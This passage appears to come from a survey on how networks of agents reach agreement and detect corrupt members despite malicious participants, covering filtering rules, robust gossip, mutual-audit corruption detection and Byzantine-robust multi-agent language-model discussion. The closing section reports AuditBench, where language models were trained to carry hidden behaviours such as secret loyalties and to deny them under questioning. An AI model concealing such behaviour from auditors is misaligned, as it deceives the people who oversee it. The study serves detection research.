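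A network with 100 links per agent therefore needs more experts, or better ones. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 agents are experts, made up of all 1,000 malicious agents and 4,000 honest ones who hold the true opinion. The inequality behind the theorem implies that at most about 2,900 other agents can be misled, so at least 6,000 agents hold the true opinion. With only 3,000 honest experts, the inequality no longer guarantees that a majority hold the true opinion. Expansion gives each expert a fair share of influence over the network, but the honest experts must still outnumber the malicious ones by a wide margin.

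In this model, the experts' opinions travel only one step. Letting agents also pass on opinions they have adopted can help or hurt. On a long line of agents, the weak adversary can place all the experts at one end, and everyone beyond them then adopts the last expert's opinion, which may well be wrong. In other networks, passing opinions on repeatedly lets the correct experts reach agents with no expert neighbours, who would otherwise have tossed a coin.

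### Agreement among almost everyone

Exact agreement is impossible when an attacker can surround an honest agent with malicious ones. If each agent has 100 links, 1,000 malicious agents can surround about ten honest ones. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed *almost-everywhere agreement*, which requires nearly all honest agents to reach the same decision but guarantees nothing for the rest. If all honest agents start with the same value, nearly all of them must decide on that value.

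They also work out exactly which agents a protocol can keep, by applying the reasoning behind the 2*f* + 1 connectivity requirement to one pair of agents at a time. If either of two sets of agents could be the malicious one, a protocol can guarantee keeping both agents in the pair only if the two sets together don't cut one off from the other.

To keep the others in agreement, Dwork and colleagues make the sparse network imitate one in which everybody has a direct link to everybody else. Each agent has an assigned set of *s* helpers, where *s* is more than four times the number of malicious agents, *f*. A message travels in three stages:

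1. The sender sends a copy to each of its helpers.
2. The copies travel to the receiver's helpers along *s* paths that share no agents.
3. The receiver's helpers pass the copies on to the receiver, which accepts the majority version.

If neither the sender nor the receiver has too many malicious agents nearby, the first and third stages each corrupt less than an eighth of the copies. Each malicious agent can corrupt at most one path in the second stage, so that stage corrupts less than a quarter. More than half of the copies therefore arrive intact. Pairs for which this works can run any ordinary agreement protocol, which treats the abandoned agents as faulty too. The malicious and abandoned agents together must make up less than a third of the network.

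When each agent has a fixed number of links, these schemes tolerate at most about n/log n malicious agents, because a typical path has a length proportional to log n. Once more than one agent in log n is malicious, most paths contain a malicious agent. Upfal overcame this limit in *Tolerating a linear number of faults in networks of bounded degree* (1992) with a method that tolerates a constant fraction of malicious agents using a constant number of links per agent. But Augustine, Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2024), in *Fully-Distributed Byzantine Agreement in Sparse Networks*, point out that each agent's computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, which makes the method unusable for large networks.

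Later researchers reduced the computation by allowing more links. King, Saia and two colleagues (2006) tolerate almost a third of the agents being malicious, while each honest agent handles an amount of data that grows only as a power of log n. Chandran, Garay and Ostrovsky (2010), in *Improved Fault Tolerance and Secure Computation on Sparse Networks*, abandon fewer agents than there are malicious ones, at least in large networks. Bafna and Minzer (2025), in *Constant Degree Networks for Almost-Everywhere Reliable Transmission*, combine a constant number of links per agent, a constant fraction of malicious agents and efficient computation. They start with a network that has more links and replace each agent with a small "cloud" of agents, each of which takes over one of the original links. The agents in a cloud share each incoming message, and nearly all the honest ones then pass on the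 same version. Repeating this replacement reduces the number of links per agent to a constant.

| Work | Links per agent | Malicious agents tolerated | Honest agents abandoned, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues, random regular graph | constant, 5 or more | n^(1 − ε), for some small ε | a multiple of *f* |
| Dwork and colleagues, special layout | 9 | a multiple of n/log n | a multiple of *f* |
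| Dwork and colleagues, committees | about 2√n | n/12 | 3*f* |
| Upfal | constant | a constant fraction of *n* | a multiple of *f* |
| King, Saia and colleagues | a power of log n | just under n/3 | a multiple of n/log n |
| Chandran and colleagues | a power of log n | a constant fraction of *n* | a multiple of *f*/log n |
| Bafna and Minzer | constant | a fraction ε of *n* | a fraction of *n* that shrinks like a power of ε |

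Most of these results leave the constants unspecified, so they don't show what happens with 10,000 agents, 100 links each and 1,000 malicious agents. The constants can be enormous. In *Deterministic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Linear Time and Communication* (2023), an algorithm that only has to tolerate crashes uses a Ramanujan graph in which each agent has 5⁸, or 390,625, links. The proofs are also intricate enough that mistakes can go unnoticed. *Scalable distributed agreement from LWE* reports that Bhangale, Liu-Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the analysis of an earlier almost-everywhere protocol. The protocol silenced some agents to reduce communication, and the original analysis didn't adequately limit how many honest agents it silenced. Their repair works for malicious minorities of just under a third.

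The committee design is an exception because its numbers are explicit. Suppose 10,000 agents are divided into 100 committees of 100. Each agent has 198 links, 99 to the other members of its committee and 99 to one member of every other committee. The members of each committee agree among themselves, and the committees then run an ordinary agreement protocol as if each were a single agent. An attacker needs 25 malicious members to spoil a committee, and the protocol can tolerate 33 spoiled committees. The guarantee covers up to n/12 malicious agents, or 833 in this example, and they can cause the network to abandon up to 2,475 honest agents. With 1,000 malicious agents, the attacker can spoil 40 committees, and the guarantee no longer applies. But if those 1,000 are scattered at random, the chance that any committee has 25 or more of them is only about one in a thousand.

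Signatures make the running example much easier. Two honest agents can then communicate if even one path between them is free of malicious agents, so the network only has to abandon the honest agents that the attacker cuts off completely. In the Ramanujan graph, this is at most 52 of the 9,000 honest agents. That is a small loss if all agents are equally important, but the attacker may choose to cut off agents that control something valuable. An abandoned agent may not notice that it has been cut off, since its malicious neighbours can pretend that the rest of the network has gone silent.

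Expansion can also repair a nearly complete agreement. In Dwork and colleagues' compression procedure, every honest agent repeatedly adopts the value that most of its neighbours report. Suppose 1,000 honest agents in the Ramanujan graph hold the wrong value and the 1,000 malicious agents report it too. By the mixing lemma, at most 880 honest agents are still wrong after one round, and at most about 470 after ten. The procedure can't start an agreement among evenly divided honest agents, because it only strengthens a large majority that already exists.

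The compression procedure requires agents to know only their neighbours. The message schemes of Dwork, Upfal and King and their colleagues require every agent to know the whole network's layout from the start, so that it knows which paths to use. Augustine and colleagues remove this requirement for any expander with a constant number of links per agent, provided the agents know the network's approximate size and how well it expands. The attacker may see everything, including the agents' random choices, but must choose in advance which agents to control. In a network of n agents, their first protocol tolerates a number of malicious agents that grows slightly more slowly than n/log n, and takes roughly n² rounds. With 10,000 agents and one round per second, that would be about three years. A second protocol tolerates somewhat fewer malicious agents and takes roughly n rounds, or just under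 three hours. Both estimates leave out logarithmic factors, which would make the times longer.

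## Can agents protect themselves by ignoring their most extreme neighbours?

Agents can agree on a number, such as a probability or a measurement, while knowing only their own neighbours in the network. In each step, every agent replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. If all the agents are honest and the network is connected, their numbers converge. This procedure is often named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. However, a single agent can decide the outcome by never changing its number.

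Suppose agents A and B estimate a temperature at 20 and 22 degrees, while a third agent, M, always reports 100. All three are linked, and at each step A and B replace their estimates with the average of the three reports. After one step, both are at about 47. Their average distance from 100 shrinks by a third at every step, so after ten steps they are above 98. Cutting the link between A and M only slows this down, because B still drifts towards M, and A drifts towards B.

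The same thing happens in any connected network, since no honest agent holds on to its original estimate. In the random-looking graph of 10,000 agents, one stubborn agent needs about 7,000 steps to halve the others' average distance from its number. If 1,000 stubborn agents are scattered at random and all report the same number, they need about seven steps.

### Dropping the extremes

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a simple defence called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). Each honest agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are malicious, and repeats three steps:

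1. It collects its neighbours' numbers and sorts them.
2. Of the numbers above its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Of the numbers below its own, it drops the F smallest in the same way.
3. It averages the remaining numbers with its own.

Older rules of this kind always dropped the F largest and F smallest numbers, so an agent could discard its own number, the only one it had reason to trust.

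If the assumption about F is right, every honest agent's number stays within the range of the honest agents' starting numbers. Any number outside that range must come from a malicious neighbour, and an agent has at most F of those, so it drops every such number. This is true for any network layout.

It is less certain that the honest agents will also agree. In the three-agent example with F = 1, A ignores M's report of 100 and moves towards B's 22. B has one number above its own and one below, so it ignores both and stays put, and the two agents converge on 22. But if M reports 0 to A and 100 to B, each of them has one number above its own and one below, ignores both, and never moves. A and B then fail to agree for the same reason that the commander and his two lieutenants did.

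### Two groups that never agree

Filtering can also prevent agreement when no agent is malicious. Suppose ten agents form two groups of five, and each agent is linked to the other four in its group and to one partner in the other group. Everyone in the first group holds 0 and everyone in the second holds 1. With F = 1, an agent in the first group receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, drops the 1 and stays at 0. Its partner likewise drops the 0 and stays at 1, so the two groups never agree.

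This network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it requires removing five agents. By Dolev's theorem, its members could therefore reach exact agreement despite two malicious agents if they relayed messages along separate paths. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes the same construction for groups of any size, and LeBlanc and colleagues give a denser version. In that version, 10,000 agents could form two fully linked groups of 5,000, with ten links from each agent to the other group. Splitting that network would require removing 5,009 agents, yet filtering with F = 10 can still prevent the two groups from reaching agreement.

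In both networks, many links join the two groups, but each agent has so few links to the other group that its filter can discard all the values it receives from there. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a network as *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty groups of agents that don't overlap, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. The network of ten is only 1-robust. An *r*-robust network always has a connectivity of at least *r*, but a network with that connectivity is not always *r*-robust.

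One agent with many outside neighbours may not be enough, because an attacker can corrupt that agent. The stricter property of *(r, s)-robustness* accounts for this. It requires that, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, either every agent in one of the groups or at least *s* agents across both have at least *r* neighbours outside their own group.

The table gives LeBlanc and colleagues' conditions for W-MSR to bring all honest agents to the same number. They distinguish Byzantine agents from attackers that must tell all their neighbours the same thing, as on a shared message board.

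| Attack | Condition on the network |
|---|---|
| At most F malicious agents in all, same message to everyone | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |
| At most F malicious neighbours per honest agent, same message to everyone | (2F + 1)-robust: sufficient; (F + 1)-robust: necessary |
| Byzantine agents, at most F in all or F per neighbourhood | Honest part of the network (F + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |

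If the whole network is (2F + 1)-robust, its honest part is (F + 1)-robust, so (2F + 1)-robustness is enough in the Byzantine case too.

The condition in the first row is sufficient because the highest honest number never rises and the lowest never falls, so each approaches a limit, and these limits must be equal. Suppose they differ. Let the upper group be the agents whose numbers are near the upper limit, and the lower group those whose numbers are near the lower limit. Since the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust and at most F agents are malicious, some honest agent in these groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. If it is in the upper group, those neighbours all hold lower numbers. It can ignore only F of them, so at least one lowers its number enough to take it out of the group. Honest agents keep leaving in this way until one of the groups has none left. If that is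 the upper group, every honest number is now below the upper limit, which is impossible because the highest honest number never falls below the limit it approaches.

The condition is also necessary. If it fails, there are two groups that together contain at most F agents with more than F neighbours outside their own group, and each group has at least one other member. The attacker corrupts the agents with more than F outside neighbours. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, the remaining members ignore every value from outside their group and never change their own.

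### How robust is a given network?

Zhang and colleagues prove that checking whether a graph is *r*-robust is coNP-complete for any *r* of 2 or more, so no known method is fast for all graphs. A network of 14 agents has about 2.4 million pairs of groups to check, and with 10,000 agents the number of pairs has almost 4,800 digits. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) turns the check into a standard optimisation problem.

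The spectral gap, however, gives a quick lower limit. In the random-looking graph, every group of up to 5,000 agents has slightly more than 40 outgoing links per member, so at least one member has 41 or more. Of any two disjoint groups, the smaller has at most 5,000 members. The graph is therefore at least 41-robust, which is enough for F = 20. (Vertex expansion would not give this result. As LeBlanc and colleagues point out, a group can have many outside neighbours without any one member having enough of them.)

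The ring lattice does slightly better. If we cut it into two halves, the agents at the ends of each half have 50 neighbours on the other side. No other pair of groups gives a lower figure, so the ring is 50-robust and F can be as high as 24. The barriers that split the ring consist of 50 malicious agents in a row, which the assumption of at most 24 malicious neighbours rules out. But the ring reaches agreement much more slowly. Even when every agent is honest, plain averaging takes about 4,000 steps to halve the most persistent disagreement on the ring, while a single step removes almost four-fifths of it in the random-looking graph.

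Suppose the 1,000 malicious agents are scattered at random across the random-looking graph, with F = 20. Only about seven of the 9,000 honest agents then have more than 20 malicious neighbours. The attacker may be able to control where those seven end up. Counting them as malicious too pushes perhaps one more agent over the limit, and the theorem covers all the others. The local rule is therefore enough to protect nearly all honest agents when the placement is random.

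Ignoring extreme neighbours works much less well when the attacker chooses where the malicious agents are in the network. Since 21 malicious neighbours can overwhelm a victim, the guarantee for all honest agents covers only 20 malicious agents in total, compared with 49 for methods that relay messages along separate paths. With 1,000 malicious agents, the mixing lemma's bound would allow more than 3,000 such victims. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stricter network requirements as a trade-off for a rule that agents can easily compute.

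Most random networks avoid the two-group problem. Zhang and colleagues consider networks in which every pair of agents is linked with the same probability. When such a network is large, it becomes *r*-robust at the same density of links as it becomes *r*-connected. For 10,000 agents and *r* = 3, their formula gives about 14 links per agent, which would be enough for F = 1.

A designer can also build in robustness from the start. LeBlanc and colleagues show that an *r*-robust network stays *r*-robust when a new agent joins with links to any *r* existing members. For example, 99 fully linked agents are 50-robust, and another 9,901 could join one at a time, each linking to 50 existing members. The resulting network would be at least as robust as the ring lattice, with about the same number of links (500,000).

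### Steering within the honest range

LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 agents in which the agent with the most links was malicious and the others started with numbers between 0 and 1. Under plain averaging, the malicious agent pulled the others out of that range. With W-MSR, they stayed inside it and agreed. But the malicious agent could still choose the number they agreed on, by starting with any number between 0 and 1 and never changing it.

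The attacker can do little harm if the honest agents are thermometers whose readings differ by half a degree. But if they are forecasters whose estimates run from 5% to 95%, it can get almost any answer it wants, so the filter does not usefully prevent capture. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), which has agents combine rankings instead of numbers, also notes that malicious agents can shift the final consensus on any graph.

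### Averaging models

Agents can also use averaging to train a model together without pooling their data. Each agent trains its own copy of the model on its own data, sends the parameters to its neighbours, and averages them with theirs. Researchers call the averaging step *gossip*. According to *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), a single Byzantine agent can drive all the honest agents' parameters to any values it chooses.

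W-MSR does not extend easily to models, because a model has many parameters. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) cites a result that, with F malicious agents and *d* parameters, a network needs at least (*d* + 2)F + 1 agents if the honest ones must converge on a mixture of their starting points. This is the familiar 3F + 1 when there is one parameter, but with a million parameters a network would need more than a million agents to tolerate a single malicious one.

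Gaucher and colleagues therefore require only that an exchange brings the honest copies closer, on average, to their mean before the exchange. In their method, each agent computes the difference between its own parameters and each neighbour's. To allow for *b* malicious neighbours, it shortens any difference longer than the 2*b*-th longest to that length. It then moves its parameters a small step in the direction of the summed differences. Malicious neighbours can still affect this step, but at least *b* honest neighbours affect it just as much.

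The guarantee depends on the *algebraic connectivity*, μ₂, of the network that remains when the malicious agents are removed. In a regular graph, μ₂ equals the spectral gap. The method works if 4*b* < μ₂. Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no method can have a guarantee based only on *b* and μ₂ unless 2*b* < μ₂. When every agent is linked to every other, 4*b* < μ₂ means that fewer than a fifth of the agents are malicious, and 2*b* < μ₂ means that fewer than a third are, which is the usual limit.

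In the random-looking graph, removing the malicious agents lowers μ₂ from about 80 to no less than 80 − *b*, so the method tolerates up to 16 malicious neighbours per agent. Earlier guarantees were far weaker. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) required the malicious share of an agent's averaging weights to be less than a thirty-second of the squared spectral gap (with the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1), which would allow one malicious neighbour out of 100. A limit of 16 is still not quite enough for the running example. With 1,000 malicious agents scattered at random, about 180 honest agents have more than 16 malicious neighbours, and counting those 180 as malicious would push hundreds of others over the limit.

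On the ring lattice, the gap of 0.02 is too small for the guarantee to cover even one malicious neighbour, although W-MSR tolerates 24. W-MSR guarantees only that the copies eventually agree on a value somewhere in the honest range, while Gaucher and colleagues want the copies to stay near the honest average. They leave open how μ₂ relates to *r*-robustness. The two layouts partly answer this question. A large gap makes a graph robust, but a graph can also be robust with almost no gap, as the ring is.

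Repeating the exchange brings the copies closer together, but it also gives the malicious agents more chances to bias them. If no honest agent in the random-looking graph has more than 10 malicious neighbours, one exchange is certain to reduce the average squared distance from the original honest mean by about a quarter. After many exchanges, Gaucher and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the squared error of the final consensus is at most about 21 times the initial spread. The real error may be much smaller, but given only this guarantee, it is possible that the agents would have done better to stop after one exchange.

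Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the eigenvectors of the graph to find the two parts of the network with the weakest links between them. The attackers then push the two parts' copies of the model in opposite directions. In a test on recognising handwritten digits, this attack disrupted three other defences more than older attacks did, while the new defence held up well.

The spectral gap may be too pessimistic a measure when nobody is attacking. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) shows that if the agents have similar data, training speed depends on the average of λ²/(1 − λ²) over all the eigenvalues λ of the averaging step. On the ring lattice, this quantity is about 3,000 for the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly, but its average is only about 1. The average doesn't indicate how secure the network is, because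 an attacker can concentrate on the slowest pattern.

Other researchers have changed how agents exchange information. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), agents contact randomly chosen peers in each round instead of keeping fixed neighbours. This works even if the attacker moves from agent to agent between rounds, and its advantage over fixed graphs was greatest when each agent had few links. The paper also criticises earlier experiments for building a well-connected honest network first and adding the malicious agents afterwards, because the honest agents in a real network may not be well connected. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026), the agents identify the malicious members before optimising the model.

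### Filtering answers from language models

Written answers can't be ordered from smallest to largest, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* sorts them by quality. In its method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers a question and sends its answer to its neighbours. It then solves the problem again and gives a score from 0 to 1 to its own answer and each one it received. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer.

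The paper requires the network to be (F + 1)-robust. Each agent then keeps at least one neighbour's answer, and every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. This protection is modest, because a plausible falsehood may score higher than that worst answer. The condition also ensures that after every agent has ignored F neighbours, at least one agent's answers can still reach all the others. But that agent may be malicious, because the filter may have removed honest answers and kept malicious ones. To keep the honest agents connected to each other even in that case, the network would have to be (2F + 1)-robust, as for W-MSR.

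Most experiments used seven agents: four running a strong model, two honest ones running a weak model, and one adversary. The test on HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, used four strong agents and three adversaries. The comparison method gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, and the adversaries always claimed complete confidence. The table shows how often the strong agents were right before and after six rounds of discussion, with ranges covering different network layouts.

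| Problems and strong model | Before | After, with filtering | After, with reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini | 77–81% | 77–80% | 41–50% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68–69% | 71–72% | 47–55% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 67–70% | 0–18% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93% | 10% |

Filtering clearly works better than trusting the confidence other agents report. It is less clear that the strong agents should have talked to their neighbours at all. On HMMT-25 they would have got every problem right by ignoring everyone, and on AIME 2025 the discussion lowered their accuracy. The weak agents gained more, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 42–44% to 55–60%.

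The adversaries were also easy to catch, because they sent answers that a weak model had given to unrelated questions. An adversary that argued for a plausible wrong answer would be a harder test. Since every layout satisfied the (F + 1)-robustness condition, the experiments can't show whether a network that violates it would do worse.

The method needs one call to a language model per agent at the start, then two per agent in each round. Answering one question takes 91 calls with seven agents and 130,000 with 10,000 agents. In the larger network, each agent would also have to read and score 100 answers at a time. An overconfident agent can give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and so stay wrong. Because every agent scores its neighbours afresh in each round, an agent that has sent nonsense five times isn't scored any lower for it the sixth time.

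## Can the honest agents find out which agents are corrupt?

Agents that filter their neighbours' messages could do better if they knew which agents were corrupt, because they could then ignore those agents permanently. But in a network of 10,000, an agent with 100 links can examine only 100 others. It has to learn about the remaining 9,899 from reports, some of which come from corrupt agents.

### Agents that check each other

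In *Corruption Detection on Networks*, Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2018) study a model that Preparata, Metze and Chien introduced in 1967 for computers whose components test one another. Each agent examines its neighbours and reports whether each one is honest or corrupt. Honest agents always report correctly, but corrupt agents can report anything. They may vouch for each other, accuse honest neighbours, or tell the truth about some neighbours to look reliable. An outside auditor, whom the attacker doesn't control, collects the reports and tries to work out which agents are corrupt.

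Finding every corrupt agent takes a lot of checking. Suppose up to 1,000 agents may be corrupt, and only 999 others check a particular agent. If those 999 are all corrupt, the auditor can't tell whether the agent they checked is honest or the thousandth corrupt one. Every agent therefore needs at least 1,000 checkers, which means 10 million checks in a network of 10,000. The running example allows only 1 million, since it has 500,000 links and each link carries one report in each direction.

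Alon and colleagues therefore let the auditor leave a few agents unclassified. Far fewer checks are then enough, as long as most agents are honest and the network expands well.

### Why the auditor needs an honest majority

Suppose half the agents are red and half are blue, and every agent vouches for neighbours of its own colour and accuses neighbours of the other. The reports would be the same whether the red agents are honest and the blue ones are lying or the other way round, so the auditor can't be certain that any particular agent is honest.

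If fewer than half the agents are honest, the corrupt ones can create the same situation. A group of them as large as the honest group behaves like the blue agents, while the remaining corrupt agents make the same reports in either case. Alon and colleagues illustrate the limit with a puzzle about a factory whose machines can test each other. An engineer can find all the working machines in a batch of 100 if 51 of them work, but may be unable to identify even one if only 50 do.

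### Classifying nearly everyone

When the honest majority is comfortable, the auditor can use a simple method. Suppose there are ten agents, of whom A to G are honest and X, Y and Z are corrupt. A to F form a ring. X is linked to A, Y is linked to D, and X and Y are linked to each other. G and Z are each linked only to X and Y. The agents make these reports:

- A to F vouch for their neighbours in the ring, but A accuses X and D accuses Y.
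- X and Y vouch for all their neighbours.
- G accuses X and Y. So does Z, although it is on their side.

The auditor keeps only the links on which both agents vouch for each other. This leaves the ring of six, the pair X and Y, and G and Z on their own. Two agents that vouch for each other must be of the same kind, because an honest agent would have accused a corrupt one. Each remaining group is therefore either entirely honest or entirely corrupt. The ring contains more than half of all the agents, so it must be honest. The auditor can now believe A and D, which means X and Y are corrupt.

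G and Z remain unclassified. Z told the truth about its accomplices, so it made the same reports as G. X and Y also said the same things about both, and no agent in the ring has checked either of them.

In a larger network, this method needs most of the honest agents to stay connected when the auditor discards their links to corrupt agents. Alon and colleagues describe the networks in which this happens as *δ-good expanders*, where δ is a number below 1/8. A network of *n* agents is a δ-good expander if it meets two conditions:

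- Every group of up to 2δn agents has more neighbours outside the group than it has members.
- Every group of at least δn agents has a link to every group of at least n/4 agents.

The second condition prevents the honest agents from splitting into two large parts with no link between them, so all but δn of them are in one group. Fewer than δn agents have no neighbour in that group, and the auditor can classify all the others from the group's reports. By Theorem 1.1 of the paper, the auditor can classify more than (1 − δ)n agents with certainty if the honest agents outnumber the corrupt ones, even by one. The number of links each agent needs depends on δ but not on the size of the network.

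If we again treat the random-looking graph with 100 links per agent as a Ramanujan graph, it narrowly qualifies, with δ at about 0.119. The auditor can therefore classify at least 8,800 of the 10,000 agents, even if 4,999 are corrupt.

With only 1,000 corrupt agents, the auditor can do better. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2020) prove in *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks* that at most 320 honest and 320 corrupt agents then remain unclassified. That bound can be lowered to 46 agents in total. As shown earlier, 1,000 corrupt agents can't cut off more than 52 honest ones, so at least 8,948 honest agents form a single group. A lemma in the 2020 paper implies that at most 46 agents have no neighbour in a group of that size, and only those agents can escape classification. The attacker can certainly hide the ten or so honest agents it can surround.

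### When the majority is slim

The simple method requires a group that contains more than half of all the agents. In the random-looking graph, the largest honest group may have up to 1,188 fewer agents than there are honest agents in total, so Alon and colleagues' theorem guarantees success only when at least about 6,200 agents are honest. With 5,001 honest agents, the corrupt ones can vouch for each other and form a rival group of about the same size.

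The auditor then has to consider the smaller groups too. If a link joins two groups, at least one report on it is an accusation, so the groups can't both be honest. The auditor therefore looks for groups that have no links between them and together contain more than half the agents.

Only one of the two large groups can belong to such a collection. Suppose instead that each belonged to one. Some smaller groups might appear in both collections, but by the first condition they have more outside neighbours than members, and those neighbours can't appear in either collection. So at least as many agents are in neither collection as are in both. The sizes of the two collections therefore add up to at most *n*, so they can't both contain more than half the agents.

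The auditor can therefore always find the answer in principle, but the search may take far too long. Alon and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### Networks in which nobody can be cleared

On the ring lattice, a small number of corrupt agents can prevent the auditor from being certain that any given agent is honest. Suppose 150 corrupt agents form three barriers of 50, which divide the rest of the ring into three stretches of about 3,283 agents. The agents in each stretch vouch for each other and accuse the barriers, while the barriers accuse everyone. If the auditor knows only that most agents are honest, any one of the stretches could be corrupt, because that stretch and the barriers are together only about a third of the network. No agent is honest in every possible case, so the auditor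 can't clear any of them, although 98.5% are honest.

An auditor who doesn't need certainty can pick a stretch at random. At most one of the three stretches can be corrupt, since two would make a majority, so the auditor will pick an honest one at least two times in three.

Knowing a tighter limit on the number of corrupt agents helps the auditor, but the same attack can still work. If removing at most εn agents breaks the network into pieces of at most εn agents each, the auditor may be unable to identify a single honest agent, even if it knows that at least (1 − 2ε)n agents are honest (Theorem 1.3 in the 2018 paper). Every large network that can be drawn without crossing links, such as a grid, has this weakness. As such a network grows, the proportion of corrupt agents needed for the attack shrinks towards zero.

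*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) studies the critical number, which is the fewest corrupt agents that can prevent an auditor from identifying any honest agent in a given network. Finding even one honest agent is useful because the auditor can believe its reports, then the reports of the agents it vouches for, and so on. The paper assumes that the auditor knows an upper limit on the number of corrupt agents. An attacker can hide every honest agent by using corrupt agents as barriers that divide the network into pieces, and corrupting one of the pieces as well. With the best choice of barriers and piece, this method needs at most twice the critical number. The table applies these results, and those of Alon and colleagues, to 10,000 agents.

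| Layout | Corrupt agents needed to hide every honest one |
|---|---|
| Random-looking graph, 100 links each | 5,000 |
| Ring lattice, 100 links each | between 683 and 1,365 |
| Star | 2 |

On the ring, the attacker would use 14 barriers of 50 and corrupt one stretch of up to 665 agents. In the star, it would corrupt the hub and one other agent. The auditor would soon realise that the hub was corrupt but couldn't clear any of the other 9,999 agents, because only the hub has checked them.

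Jin and colleagues also give a simple way to find an honest agent. Whenever one agent accuses another, at least one of the two is corrupt, so the auditor removes both. It repeats this until no accusations remain, then picks the largest group left. The agents in that group are all honest if the number of corrupt agents is at most half the critical number. The auditor doesn't need to know either number to use the method, but it needs some reason to think the condition holds before it can rely on the result.

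The attacker may have a harder task than the auditor. If an unproven conjecture called the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis is true, even approximating the critical number is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, in which case no fast method could find a nearly minimal set of agents to corrupt in every network. But some networks are easier to attack than others, and on the ring lattice an attacker can easily see where to put the barriers. Jin and colleagues warn that a real auditing network may also have obvious weak points, such as a few powerful institutions that audit only each other.

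### Doing without an auditor

The central auditor is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it controls every verdict. The 2020 paper by Alon and colleagues shows that the honest agents can identify corrupt agents without an auditor if every agent has a unique name that its neighbours know. Each agent tells its neighbours which agents it believes are honest or corrupt, and adds to its own list whatever it hears from neighbours it has found to be honest. In the running example, at least 8,948 honest agents end up with the same correct list, which leaves out at most 46 agents.

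With enough links, this works even if most agents are corrupt. If each of 10,000 agents had 1,000 links and 1,900 of the agents were honest, most of the honest agents could classify all but about 630 agents. The argument about red and blue agents still applies to an outsider with no reason to prefer one side, but an honest agent knows that it is honest, so it can start by trusting its own checks.

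### When honest agents make mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that honest agents are never wrong about their neighbours. The method of keeping links on which both agents vouch for each other depends heavily on this assumption, because a corrupt agent can join the honest group if just one honest neighbour mistakenly vouches for it. Suppose the corrupt agents are scattered at random, so that each has about 90 honest neighbours, and each of those neighbours has a 1% chance of overlooking the corruption. About 60% of the corrupt agents would then have at least one honest neighbour vouching for them, so the auditor would declare about 600 of the 1,000 corrupt agents to be honest.

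The auditor can correct random mistakes by repeating each question. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) considers honest agents that answer each question correctly with a fixed probability, independently of their earlier answers. If that probability is 90%, the auditor can ask each question 21 times and take the majority answer. Honest agents carry out about 900,000 checks in the running example, and only about one of those checks would then give the wrong verdict.

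The number of questions the auditor needs depends on the size of the honest majority. Alweiss shows that if honest agents clearly outnumber corrupt ones and the network expands well, a number proportional to *n* is enough to classify nearly all agents. If the two groups are almost equal in size, the auditor needs a number proportional to *n* log *n*. With fewer questions, it would get no reliable information about some agents, and whether those agents are honest or corrupt could determine which group is larger.

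Alweiss also reports that, for networks with a large spectral gap, Noga Alon suggested classifying each agent by the majority of its neighbours' reports. The mixing lemma's limit of 247 agents applies here too, so this rule misjudges at most that many in the random-looking graph if the honest reports are correct. The rule is much less sensitive to mistakes than the first method because one wrong report rarely changes a majority.

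Repeating a test doesn't help with systematic mistakes. If a corrupt agent can fool a particular test, it will probably fool it 21 times out of 21, and if all its neighbours use that test, it will fool them all.

### Can one AI system tell that another is corrupt?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI auditor can uncover hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or excessive deference to users, and then trained them not to admit to it. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the AI company Anthropic, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

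At least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of the runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many different opening passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

The results depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the suspect models. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had also received the stronger training against confessing. An attacker would presumably choose whichever training method makes detection hardest.

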